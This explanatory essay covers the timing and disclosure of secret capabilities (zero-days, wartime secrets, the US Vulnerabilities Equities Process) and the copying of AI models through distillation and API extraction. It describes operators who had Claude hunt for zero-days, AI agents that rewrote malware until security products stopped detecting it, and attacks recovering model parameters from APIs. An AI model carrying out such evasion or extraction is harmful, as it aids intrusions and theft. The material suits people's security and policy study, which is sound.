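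A flaw can remain useful after a patch is released. Herr and colleagues noted that users and organisations often take months or longer to install patches, and Ablon and Bogart wrote that the vast majority of cyber operations use flaws that are already public. The shortcut flaw remained among the most exploited for years. Attackers were still using the Coruna kit in 2026, although it works only against versions of iOS from 2023 or earlier.

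But these late attacks are not worth much to the flaw's original owner. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that attackers need zero-days for targets that install patches promptly, and can use known flaws against everybody else. An intelligence agency that wants to enter one well-run ministry may be unable to use a flaw once the ministry updates its computers, while a thief who will accept any victim can keep using it for years. Discovery can thus lead more attackers to use a flaw while making it almost useless to the agency that found it first.

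When defenders stop one part of a cyber weapon, its owner may have to replace only that part. Ablon and Bogart distinguished the exploit, which gets an attacker into a computer, from the implant, the program that stays there and does the work. A patch stops the exploit, so the owner must find another flaw. If security software starts detecting the implant, the owner can rewrite it and send it in through the same flaw, unless someone has found that too.

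Even before AI, replacing an exploit did not take especially long if the owner had another flaw ready. In RAND's study, researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit and finished 71% of their exploits within a month. Ablon and Bogart thought a few spare vulnerabilities might be enough, because the ones in their data lasted a long time and others rarely found the same ones. But they advised attackers to rely on any particular zero-day mostly for short-term plans.

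An owner who uses one exploit could also lose any others that share its technique. Some sellers told Ablon and Bogart that they would supply similar exploits to different customers only if they could reasonably expect that the discovery of one would not lead to the discovery of the other.

### Faster searches for flaws

AI can shorten the life of a secret flaw by helping other people find it. Anthropic described a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for vulnerabilities around the clock. One of their automated searches, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, while RAND's specialists found 29 in their best year.

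The comparison favors the students, since RAND counted working exploits and most of the students' findings may not have led to any. But the students did find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in their own laboratory.

How many existing secrets such searches expose will depend on how many flaws there are. Ablon and Bogart offered two explanations for the small overlap they found. Flaws might be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. If flaws are numerous, AI will help every attacker find more of them without making any particular secret much more likely to be discovered, at least until defenders have fixed a large share. If flaws are scarce and AI makes them easy to find, attackers and defenders will keep finding the same ones.

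Popular AI models may also make searchers more alike. Herr and colleagues counted two parties finding a flaw with the same tool as a real second discovery, and argued that malicious searchers are more likely to get a tool that is widely available. Ablon and Bogart thought that private researchers avoided finding the same flaws as the public partly by using different techniques. That advantage may shrink if everyone uses the same few models to search the same programs. RAND's median of five years describes flaws that people found, and that other people were looking for, before 2017, so it is probably too long for a flaw that somebody keeps secret today.

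### Cheaper replacements

AI also reduces what an owner loses when defenders recognise a tool. Anthropic reported that operators it linked to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, used AI agents while spying on Ukrainian and other European targets. The agents checked whether security products recognised the operators' malicious programs. If a product detected a program, the agents rewrote it until the products no longer did, with little human involvement.

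Previously, a new detection rule forced spies to build new tools, so good defences made spying more expensive. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted this cost back onto defenders. It said a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", replace tools faster than defenders could write rules to catch them.

The operation is good evidence that an attacker can automate the replacement of implants, but weaker evidence about exploits. Rewriting a program so that security software no longer recognises it does not reopen a patched flaw. The group got into organisations mainly by tricking people into giving it access to their email accounts, which did not require a secret flaw. For iPhones it used DarkSword, the exploit kit that Roshan and Stein also found in a mass campaign against iPhone users, so it shared a capability with other attackers instead of having a new one of its own.

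An attacker with AI can also get more out of a weapon before defenders react. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who found a way into one AI company and tried it, with small changes, against about thirty such companies in four days. If defenders take weeks to detect and fix a weakness, an attacker who can reach every target in a few days loses little when they fix it.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and gives no single answer on whether attackers or defenders will benefit. The cases from 2026 show at least that a group can now replace an implant automatically, but still needs a new flaw to replace a patched exploit.

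Automated rebuilding can also expose the attacker to the company that provides the AI model. Anthropic could describe the Russian operation in such detail, and could cut the group off, because the group had worked through Claude on Anthropic's servers. Attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would not reveal their work in this way.

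## When is it worth using a secret capability?

In early 1942 Joan Curran, a researcher at Britain's main radar laboratory, worked out how to blind German radar with strips of paper backed with aluminium foil. Each strip was half as long as the radar's wavelength, so it returned a strong echo, and an aircraft could drop bundles of them to fill an operator's screen with false targets. The British called the strips Window but did not use them for more than a year.

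The British were afraid that Germany would copy the idea. Frederick Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, pointed out that the German air force could quickly make such strips and use them in new bombing raids on British cities. The commands responsible for Britain's fighters and anti-aircraft guns blocked the use of Window until July 1943, by which time Britain had newer radar that it expected to work despite the foil. RAF Bomber Command first dropped the strips over Hamburg that month. German searchlights wandered, the guns fired at random, and the British lost only 12 of 791 bombers on the first night. A week of raids on the city killed more than 40,000 civilians.

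Germany already had the same device, called Düppel, and had withheld it for the same reason. German scientists therefore learned little from Britain's use of Window, but Germany no longer had a reason to hold back. The German air force dropped its own foil on the night of 7 October 1943, eleven weeks after the first Hamburg raid, and again in its bombing campaign against Britain from January to May 1944. By then it had few bombers, and British night fighters often found them despite the foil. Lindemann was right that Germany would reply in kind, but because of the delay, the reply did Britain little harm. But the delay also meant that Bomber Command flew over Germany for more than a year without a device that worked.

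The Germans also found partial counters. Their ground controllers sent fighters to where the foil was thickest, because the bombers were likely to be there, and their engineers modified the radars to reduce the foil's effect. Air forces and navies still use foil or similar material, so exposure reduced its value but did not eliminate it.

### Cover for decrypted messages

Allied codebreakers found a way to use a secret repeatedly without exposing it. They could read many German Enigma messages, but each success based on a message might make the Germans suspect their cipher. Commanders therefore had orders not to act on a decrypted message unless the enemy could plausibly attribute the action to another source. Before attacking a Mediterranean supply convoy whose route they knew from decrypts, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy's crews could see it. In April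 1943, American pilots used a decrypted itinerary to shoot down the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, and the Americans then spread a story that coastal observers had spotted his aircraft.

The Allies had good reason to take this trouble. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the codebreakers could not read those submarines' messages for about ten months. They would have lost far more intelligence if the German military as a whole had stopped trusting Enigma. German investigators examined the cipher's security several times during the war and each time concluded that it was sound.

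Cover stories could protect the codebreakers' secret because a sunk convoy can have many explanations. No cover story could have explained the foil strips that fell on Hamburg when the British used Window to jam German radar, so they could only choose when to reveal it.

### A threshold for use

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a mathematical model of when to use a secret capability. It adapts a 1979 model of surprise by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and compares the problem to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. Waiting for an important event makes the deception more valuable, but if the owner waits too long, the enemy may discover the agent first.

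In the model, the owner of a capability knows what is at stake today, but for next year it knows only how likely high and low stakes are. It can estimate the capability's persistence, P, which is the chance that it will still work next year if left unused, and its stealth, S, which is the chance that it will still work next year if used now. The owner also values future gains slightly less than present ones. Axelrod and Iliev set this discount factor, w, at 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

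Let V be the value of the capability to its owner, counting all the future chances to use it. If the stakes today are s, using the capability brings s now and leaves a future worth wSV. Waiting brings nothing now and leaves a future worth wPV. Using it is better when s + wSV is greater than wPV, which means that s must exceed the threshold

T = w(P − S)V

P − S is the extra risk of losing the capability by using it. Multiplying this by the capability's discounted value gives the expected future value lost by using it today. Axelrod and Iliev found the same value for the best threshold by calculating V for each possible threshold and choosing the one with the highest V.

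The threshold T depends on V, and V depends on how well the owner chooses T, so the two must be solved together. If the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the second equation is (1 − wP)V = (1 − T)²/2. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the stakes exceed the threshold, counting years when they fall short as zero. Three examples with w = 0.9 show how the answer changes.

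| Persistence | Stealth | Threshold | Chance of use in a year | Value at this threshold | Value if used at every chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 51% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 79% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 68% | 1.20 | 1.09 |

In the first row, the capability would probably last if unused, but using it almost always ends it. The owner should let about half of all opportunities pass, which raises the capability's value by 24%. In the second row, using the capability is just as likely to end it, but it has only a 50% chance of surviving the year even if unused. The owner should use it in most years, and passing up the other opportunities adds only 4% to its value.

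The third row has the same persistence as the first but much better stealth. The owner risks less with each use, so the threshold for using the capability falls and its value rises by three quarters. Cover for decrypted messages had this kind of effect. It made the secret safer to use, so commanders could use it for more ordinary purposes and it was worth more.

Persistence and stealth both make a capability more valuable, but persistence is a reason to wait and stealth is a reason to use it. Even a capability that never decayed while unused and was always lost when used would have a threshold of only about 0.63 in this example. An owner who keeps waiting for the perfect occasion gives up gains now for later ones that count for less.

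Axelrod and Iliev illustrated the model with a die roll that sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, and assumed that stealth is half of persistence. With a persistence of 0.1, the owner should always use the capability. With a persistence of 0.9, it should wait for a roll of 3 or more. They then considered stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which are closer to international affairs because rare crises matter far more than ordinary years. At the same persistence of 0.9, the owner should now wait for stakes of 16 or 32. Criminals who steal card numbers face stakes that hardly vary, so they do best to use a capability at once and for as long as it works.

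Axelrod and Iliev warned that a rival may be holding back its best capabilities for a crisis, so a country that sees only minor attacks in quiet years might underestimate what its rivals can do.

### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. They thought Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, and high stealth because its makers had carefully disguised the sabotage. The stakes were high, since delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a bomb. All three favoured early use, and Stuxnet's makers apparently did use it early.

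The attack on Saudi Aramco in 2012 had little stealth. The company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days, and mistakes in the program suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev, who attributed the attack to Iran, thought it came when it did because Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They also suggested that the Chinese army spied on American companies constantly, rather than saving its tools for a crisis, because it expected the tools to stop working soon even if unused, or expected many of its targets not to notice.

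These explanations are plausible, but they are a weak test of the model. Nobody outside the governments concerned could measure the stakes, so Axelrod and Iliev inferred them partly from the behaviour they wanted to explain. Almost any decision to attack fits the model if one assumes the stakes were high enough.

The fourth case, which didn't involve computers, was the only one in which Axelrod and Iliev concluded that the owner had made a mistake. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which supplied 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, metals needed for electronics and cars, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that nobody could threaten them this way again. Axelrod and Iliev argued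 that China could have kept this power for years but used it up in a minor dispute.

The 2014 analysis probably exaggerated how much leverage China lost by restricting rare-earth exports in 2010. When China restricted them again in 2025, during its trade conflict with the United States, foreign manufacturers still depended on its supply. Building mines and refineries takes longer than installing a patch, and buyers go back to the cheapest supplier when a crisis passes. The capability's stealth, meaning its chance of still working after it is used, was therefore higher than it seemed in 2014, which makes the 2010 decision look less rash under the model.

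### What the model leaves out

Owners rarely have the numbers required by the model. For persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that others independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of flaws in two browsers over three years, and concluded that persistence was close to 1. But ordinary changes to software also disable exploits. Ablon and Bogart measured a median exploit life of about five years, which corresponds to a yearly persistence of roughly 0.87. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev had an estimate that the average zero-day attack lasts 312 days, but that average can include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

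A larger omission is that, in the model, using a capability can end its usefulness but cannot help anyone else copy it. Lindemann objected to Window because of the risk of copying, and Buckeye and APT31, the Chinese groups that copied American exploits, show that this risk also applies to cyber weapons. An owner who expects a copy should add the likely harm from it to the threshold. That harm is greatest for a country whose own computers run the same software as its target's. The British reduced this harm by waiting until they had better radar, but the model's only test is whether today's stakes are high enough.

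Axelrod and Iliev acknowledged that a fuller treatment would have two sides, each able to attack and to learn from the other. They also conceded that the gains from Stuxnet should have included effects its makers probably did not expect. Its escape did harm by breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, but it also helped by alerting the operators of American infrastructure to a real danger.

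The model also treats each capability by itself. An owner with several ways into the same target loses less by using one of them, and should set the threshold lower. Axelrod and Iliev also considered how a market for zero-days changes the calculation. As more people search for flaws, each flaw is more likely to be found, so persistence falls and owners should use their exploits sooner. Prices should also fall, because supply increases and each exploit stays usable for less time.

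The Conversation's *New cyber-attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet* (2014) suggested that the model's simplicity might for now be "more a strength than a weakness", because strategists were still at an early stage in thinking about cyber weapons. That seems fair. The formula cannot determine when an agency should strike, but to apply it the agency must estimate both the chance of losing the capability by using it and the chance of losing it by waiting.

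### Showing a capability to deter a rival

A state can also gain by letting a rival know what it could do. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it, so the machine deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts from this film to discuss secret capabilities and deterrence. Real armed forces face a harder problem than the film's Soviet leaders because many real capabilities depend on secrecy, whereas Kubrick's machine would have worked just as well after an announcement.

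Suppose a navy has learned to track its rival's missile submarines. If it says nothing, the rival will bargain as though its submarines were safe. If it reveals what it can do, the rival may be more cautious, but may also change its patrols or build quieter submarines, and the advantage may be gone when a war comes.

Most earlier scholars thought that states had few incentives to reveal capabilities of this kind. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019/20), qualified this view for states that compete over many years of peace. They found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could potentially duplicate it and the adversary may not be able to develop countermeasures. Both conditions have a counterpart in the threshold formula. An owner who can duplicate a capability loses less by revealing it. If the adversary would struggle to counter the capability, it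 will probably still work after the adversary knows of it, which means its stealth is high.

By this reasoning, a state should rarely reveal a zero-day. Anyone who learns where the flaw is can have it patched, which is easy and almost certain to work. A state can let rivals know that it has skilled hackers and past successes, but it cannot prove that it has a way into a particular network without giving the network's owner a reason to look for it. Submarine tracking is a better candidate for disclosure, because a fleet takes many years to replace.

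Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, described the article as a challenge to conventional wisdom about the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article in a letter that opens the exchange *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), raising the danger that the technology behind a capability will spread. Lindemann's worry also applies in peacetime. A rival that cannot counter a capability may still be able to build its own, and a demonstration gives it a reason to try and proof that it can be done.

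A government can reveal part of a capability and keep the rest secret. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how governments choose which capabilities to reveal, and how and when to reveal them, using American cases that include two stealth aircraft. The US Air Force flew the F-117 in secret for years before acknowledging it in 1988. It showed the B-2 bomber to the press that same year, before the aircraft had flown. Soviet planners learned from the B-2's outline that their air defences might need expensive changes, but the outline did not reveal the materials or manufacturing methods to Soviet engineers. A cyber weapon is harder to disclose partially, because a general description of the flaw it exploits may be enough for a specialist to find that flaw.

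### Intelligence gain and loss

Armed forces face a related choice when they can either keep listening to an enemy system or attack it. American planners compare the two options in an intelligence gain and loss assessment. Before a commander bombs a radio station or disables a server, intelligence staff estimate what information the attack would cut off and whether the force has another source for it. The commander then weighs that loss against the benefit of the attack.

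In 2010 The Washington Post reported on a dispute over a website that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to gather information about extremists. In 2008 the US military concluded that fighters were using the site to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, and wanted to shut it down. The CIA objected that it would lose a valuable source. The military won the argument and dismantled the site, unintentionally disrupting more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

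In the model's terms, an intruder can use the same access either to spy or to destroy. Spying brings modest gains each year and usually has high stealth, so an agency can keep doing it. Destroying something brings a large gain once, and the victim will almost certainly notice. An intruder who could do either should therefore often keep spying until a crisis makes the larger gain worth losing the source.

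The benefit of using a capability is hard to weigh against the value of keeping it secret. A commander can see the attacks that an enemy website supports, but an analyst can only guess what next year's messages on it would have revealed. The people making the estimate also have competing interests, because the intelligence agency loses its source while the armed force gets the credit for the attack on the website.

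### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government that finds a zero-day can also tell the software's maker, so that the flaw is fixed for everybody, including its own citizens. Neither the model nor the gain and loss assessment includes this option. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests of the agencies involved. The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* (2025), the government acknowledged the process then to rebut a news report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for two years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that until 2013 the NSA had reviewed only its own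 discoveries and that the wider process had barely operated.

Under the 2010 rules, which the government released in 2016 in response to a lawsuit, the agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how the decision would affect their work. If they disagree, a board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to act. Every year, the board reconsiders each decision to withhold a flaw, and it does so within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw. The board can also choose a partial measure, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may exploit the flaw.

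The government's revised rules, published in 2017, list what the board must consider. On the defensive side, the board asks how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. On the operational side, it asks how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police or military work, whether the agencies have alternatives, and whether disclosure would reveal how they operate. It must also consider harm to American companies and to relations with other countries. The rules favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

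These criteria correct an assumption in Axelrod and Iliev's model, that the only downside of waiting is the risk that the capability will stop working. A government that withholds a flaw also leaves its own hospitals and banks open to attack by anyone else who finds it. A high chance that others will find the flaw is therefore a reason to use it soon if the government considers only its own operations, but a reason to disclose it if the government also considers the public.

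Once a flaw is public, victims who kept old records of network traffic can search them for signs of an attack and may discover operations that had remained secret for years. An agency that has used a flaw many times therefore has more to lose from disclosure than one that has just found it.

### How many flaws the government keeps

The government has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. The first official numbers came in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2025. Agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, including 29 that were new to the process and 10 that the board had withheld in earlier years.

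The document does not give the number of flaws that the board decided to keep. If the 90% claim applied to the 29 new flaws, the board kept about three of that year's submissions. A few flaws a year can still add up to a sizeable stock if they last for years, and the 10 reconsidered flaws show that some stock existed. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reported an estimate by Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, that the NSA held only dozens of flaws. He had expected hundreds, and had moderate confidence in his estimate. It is compatible with the official figures, but both could leave out many flaws, because those that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and some that it gets from foreign governments are exempt from review.

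Critics want to know why the board disclosed the 10 older flaws after previously choosing to keep them secret. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Zero Day that each earlier review must have concluded that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. If the board disclosed them because it had caught other attackers using them, the public would have a rare measurement of how often outsiders find a government's secret flaws. Moussouris also doubted that the board could judge the risk at all. Even Microsoft, where she used to work, struggles to determine how many medical devices or banking machines contain a given piece of its code.

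The government does not know how many of the 39 flaws have since been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. According to an analysis in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, a disclosure without a patch is a net harm, because the agencies lose the use of the flaw and nobody becomes safer. So the 39 disclosures cannot show how much the process has improved security.

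Others object that outsiders can check too little. Kenway and Garcia (2021) concluded in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, listed demands that the process include members from the private sector, use agreed standards for assessing flaws and keep flaws secret for shorter periods. An aide to Wyden complained that the public cannot see how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend.

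Some specialists think the critics ask too much. When civil liberties groups called for a separate review of every flaw, regular public reports and disclosure of all flaws after a short time, Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who had each founded a security consultancy, called this a "mindbogglingly terrible idea", according to Fortune. A fixed deadline would let rivals estimate how long an American exploit can last, and would force agencies to give up flaws that nobody else was likely to find. Publishing yearly totals, including the number of flaws withheld, would reveal much less about any particular operation, and the government has not explained why those totals must stay secret.

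The president can change any part of the process except the duty to report to Congress, which is law. Healey told Zero Day in 2025 that the Trump administration might make keeping flaws the default. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel's *After the Flood* called for changes to the process because AI is about to uncover many more flaws.

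## How can an AI model be copied from its answers?

An intelligence agency can leave an exploit unused until the stakes justify revealing it, but an AI company that sells access to a model has to keep giving answers. Anyone who collects enough of them can train another model on them, a method called distillation that developers first used to shrink their own models.

### Matching a teacher's probabilities

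A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Programs that recognise images similarly compute a probability for each possible label.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that needed less computation to run. They trained the small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that the large one, the teacher, gave to each possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's final choice. For example, a network that recognises a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". A student that learns to match these probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

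The same is true of words. Suppose a teacher model with a vocabulary of only three words must continue the sentence "The soup was too".

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| salty | 29% | 29% | 1% |
| blue | 1% | 1% | 29% |

If the teacher picks "hot" and an observer sees only that word, the two students look equally good, since both gave it a 70% probability. The full table shows that student B's other predictions about soup are strange.

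Training software measures the difference with a number called the loss, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and Σ is the sum over all the words. If the software has only the teacher's chosen word, "hot", the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, for both students. With the full table it is 0.65 for student A, the lowest value possible with this teacher, and 1.60 for student B. Training on the table would therefore leave A unchanged and correct B. Training on the single word would push both students towards answering "hot" every time.

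A very confident teacher gives almost all its probability to one answer, so the rest of the table hardly affects the loss. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the raw scores behind the probabilities by a number T, the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities for the three words become 56.7%, 36.5% and 6.8%. Where they also knew the correct answers, they combined two losses:

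L = (1 − a) T² C(teacher, student) + a C(correct answer, student)

C is the cross-entropy, and a is a small weight. The first term uses the raised temperature for both networks, and the second uses a temperature of 1, as the student does after training. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the first term's effect on the student's weights.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the images alone, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities had indicated which 2s and 8s looked a little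 like a 3.

### What customers of an API see

Customers usually get the teacher's words without the table of probabilities. The AI research newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Interconnects, points out that this makes distillation in the original sense impossible through an API. Distillation now mostly means training on synthetic data, which is text that one model writes and another learns to predict. At each step the student sees only the word the teacher chose. Over many similar sentences, the teacher will write "salty" about as often as its probabilities imply, so the student can still learn the pattern, but it needs far more examples.

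A student model learns different things from different kinds of output. Final answers show it the facts, format and tone of a good reply, but little about how to reach one. Reasoning traces add the intermediate steps, including checks and corrections, so the student can learn how to work through a problem. Records of an agent's tool use show which programs the agent ran, what they returned and what it did next, which teaches the student to carry out long tasks and recover from errors.

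A teacher can also grade another model's answers, and the grades can serve as scores in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own models. DeepSeek's V3 model compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and used them to train a program that scored the answers of a newer model, R1, for helpfulness. Grades are useful to a copier because the student can improve on its own attempts without having to imitate the teacher's wording.

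The outputs worth copying change over time. According to Interconnects, most leading models are already better at maths than most people need, so a copier could learn maths from many of them. Skill in long agentic tasks was rarer when the article appeared, and Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies mostly concerned outputs from such tasks.

### From simple predictors to chatbots

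An observer can copy the simplest models exactly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested online services from Amazon and BigML that let businesses train a model and offer its predictions to others. They trained their own models on these services, then copied them using only the predictions. Copying a model that recognised digits took 650 queries, and copying one based on a survey about steak took 4,013. The copies matched the originals on every input they tested, and the slowest copy took 35 minutes.

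The services made this easy by giving a confidence value with each prediction. For some types of model, each value gives an equation whose unknowns are the model's parameters, so an observer needs only about as many answers as there are parameters. Without the confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. They also warned that a copy can help someone defeat the original. For instance, someone who has copied a spam filter can use the copy to work out which messages will get through.

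Nobody can copy a chatbot this way, because it has billions of parameters and can receive any text as input. By early 2023, however, several groups had cheaply trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The researchers gathered the general conversations from places where users had already posted them, so this part required no requests to ChatGPT.

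Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models were no better than before training, and sometimes worse. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did too in 13% of cases, and the trained model in 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who did not know the subject or take time to check could easily mistake this confidence for accuracy.

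A narrower form of copying worked much better. On a test of factual questions, the largest model scored 20 before imitation and 15 after training on general conversations. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it on 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers similar to those in the test, it scored 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. They concluded that broad imitation would require a huge and varied set of answers, and that starting from a more capable base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

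Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the parameters of commercial models. Their method relied on APIs that showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. For less than $20, they reconstructed a mathematically equivalent version of the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer turns the model's internal state, a list of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, into a score for every token. For a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the length of the list, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

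OpenAI approved the experiment in advance, and both it and Google later changed their APIs to make such attacks harder. The final layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run it. But the list's length often indicates a model's overall size, which companies had kept secret. The experiment also showed that small conveniences in an API can expose some of a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

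### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher. It had R1 write 800,000 training samples, then fine-tuned (further trained) six smaller open-weight models on them. These students were Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see its full reasoning, so the students show what distillation from text can achieve under good conditions.

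In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little data could be enough. They collected reasoning traces and answers to 1,000 questions from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which showed its reasoning to API customers at the time. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

The table gives scores on two tests. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions.

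| Model | Training data or method | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Starting point for s1 | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 Gemini samples | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 Gemini samples | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| R1's student, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 R1 samples | 72.6% | 62.1% |
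| Gemini Flash Thinking | Teacher of s1 | 60.0% | not tested |
| R1 | Teacher of the six students | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The value of a teacher is clearest in a comparison between R1's student and the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The second model trained for more than 10,000 steps, which took enormous computing power, and still scored about 26 points lower on AIME. The student benefited from the reinforcement learning DeepSeek had already done on R1, without repeating it.

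The s1 model scored 56.7% on AIME and its teacher, Gemini, scored 60%, a gap of one problem on a test of only 30. Two of the 17 problems s1 solved came from a technique unrelated to Gemini, in which software stopped the model from ending its reasoning too early. More surprisingly, the grading program marked only 53.6% of the answers in the training data as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 samples they had collected was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000.

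The Qwen model in *s1* probably already knew a good deal of mathematics and learned from the traces to use it by working longer and checking itself. This would reconcile the result with the finding that imitators learn only style. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result this way, arguing that the ability to reason was already latent in the model. Gudibande and colleagues likewise thought that fine-tuning mainly helps a model draw on what it learned earlier. The answers an observer collects can bring out a skill that the student nearly has, but cannot easily supply knowledge that it lacks.

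Reasoning traces are therefore among the most revealing outputs a company can show. Google soon stopped showing Gemini's traces, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. By then the s1 researchers no longer needed them. For an improved version, s1.1, they replaced the Gemini traces with traces from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Anyone can download R1 and read its reasoning in full, so a company that hides its own traces protects only the abilities in which its model is better than the open ones.

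### What a copy still lacks

A student's size limits what it can learn. R1's Qwen students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME. The smallest easily beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but did much worse on the science questions, with 33.8% against 49.9%. The Qwen students' programming contest ratings ranged from 954 to 1,691, compared with 2,029 for R1. Matching a frontier model therefore requires starting with a large and capable model, which is expensive to train.

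The student also learns little about tasks that the samples do not cover. To teach a wide range of skills, a developer needs far more text than Gudibande and colleagues used. Olmo 3, a model built by American researchers, had a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as they used. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons they had not expected. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that even students with full access to the teacher's probabilities picked up its mistakes disproportionately, and that random controls often matched the accuracy gains credited to distillation.

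Reinforcement learning is the most expensive stage that a copier cannot skip if it wants to compete with the best models. In this stage a model learns from its own attempts, so a teacher can provide questions, examples and grades, but not the attempts. The copier has to generate those on its own hardware, which takes most of the computing power, according to Interconnects. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1's students, although its researchers expected it to improve them substantially.

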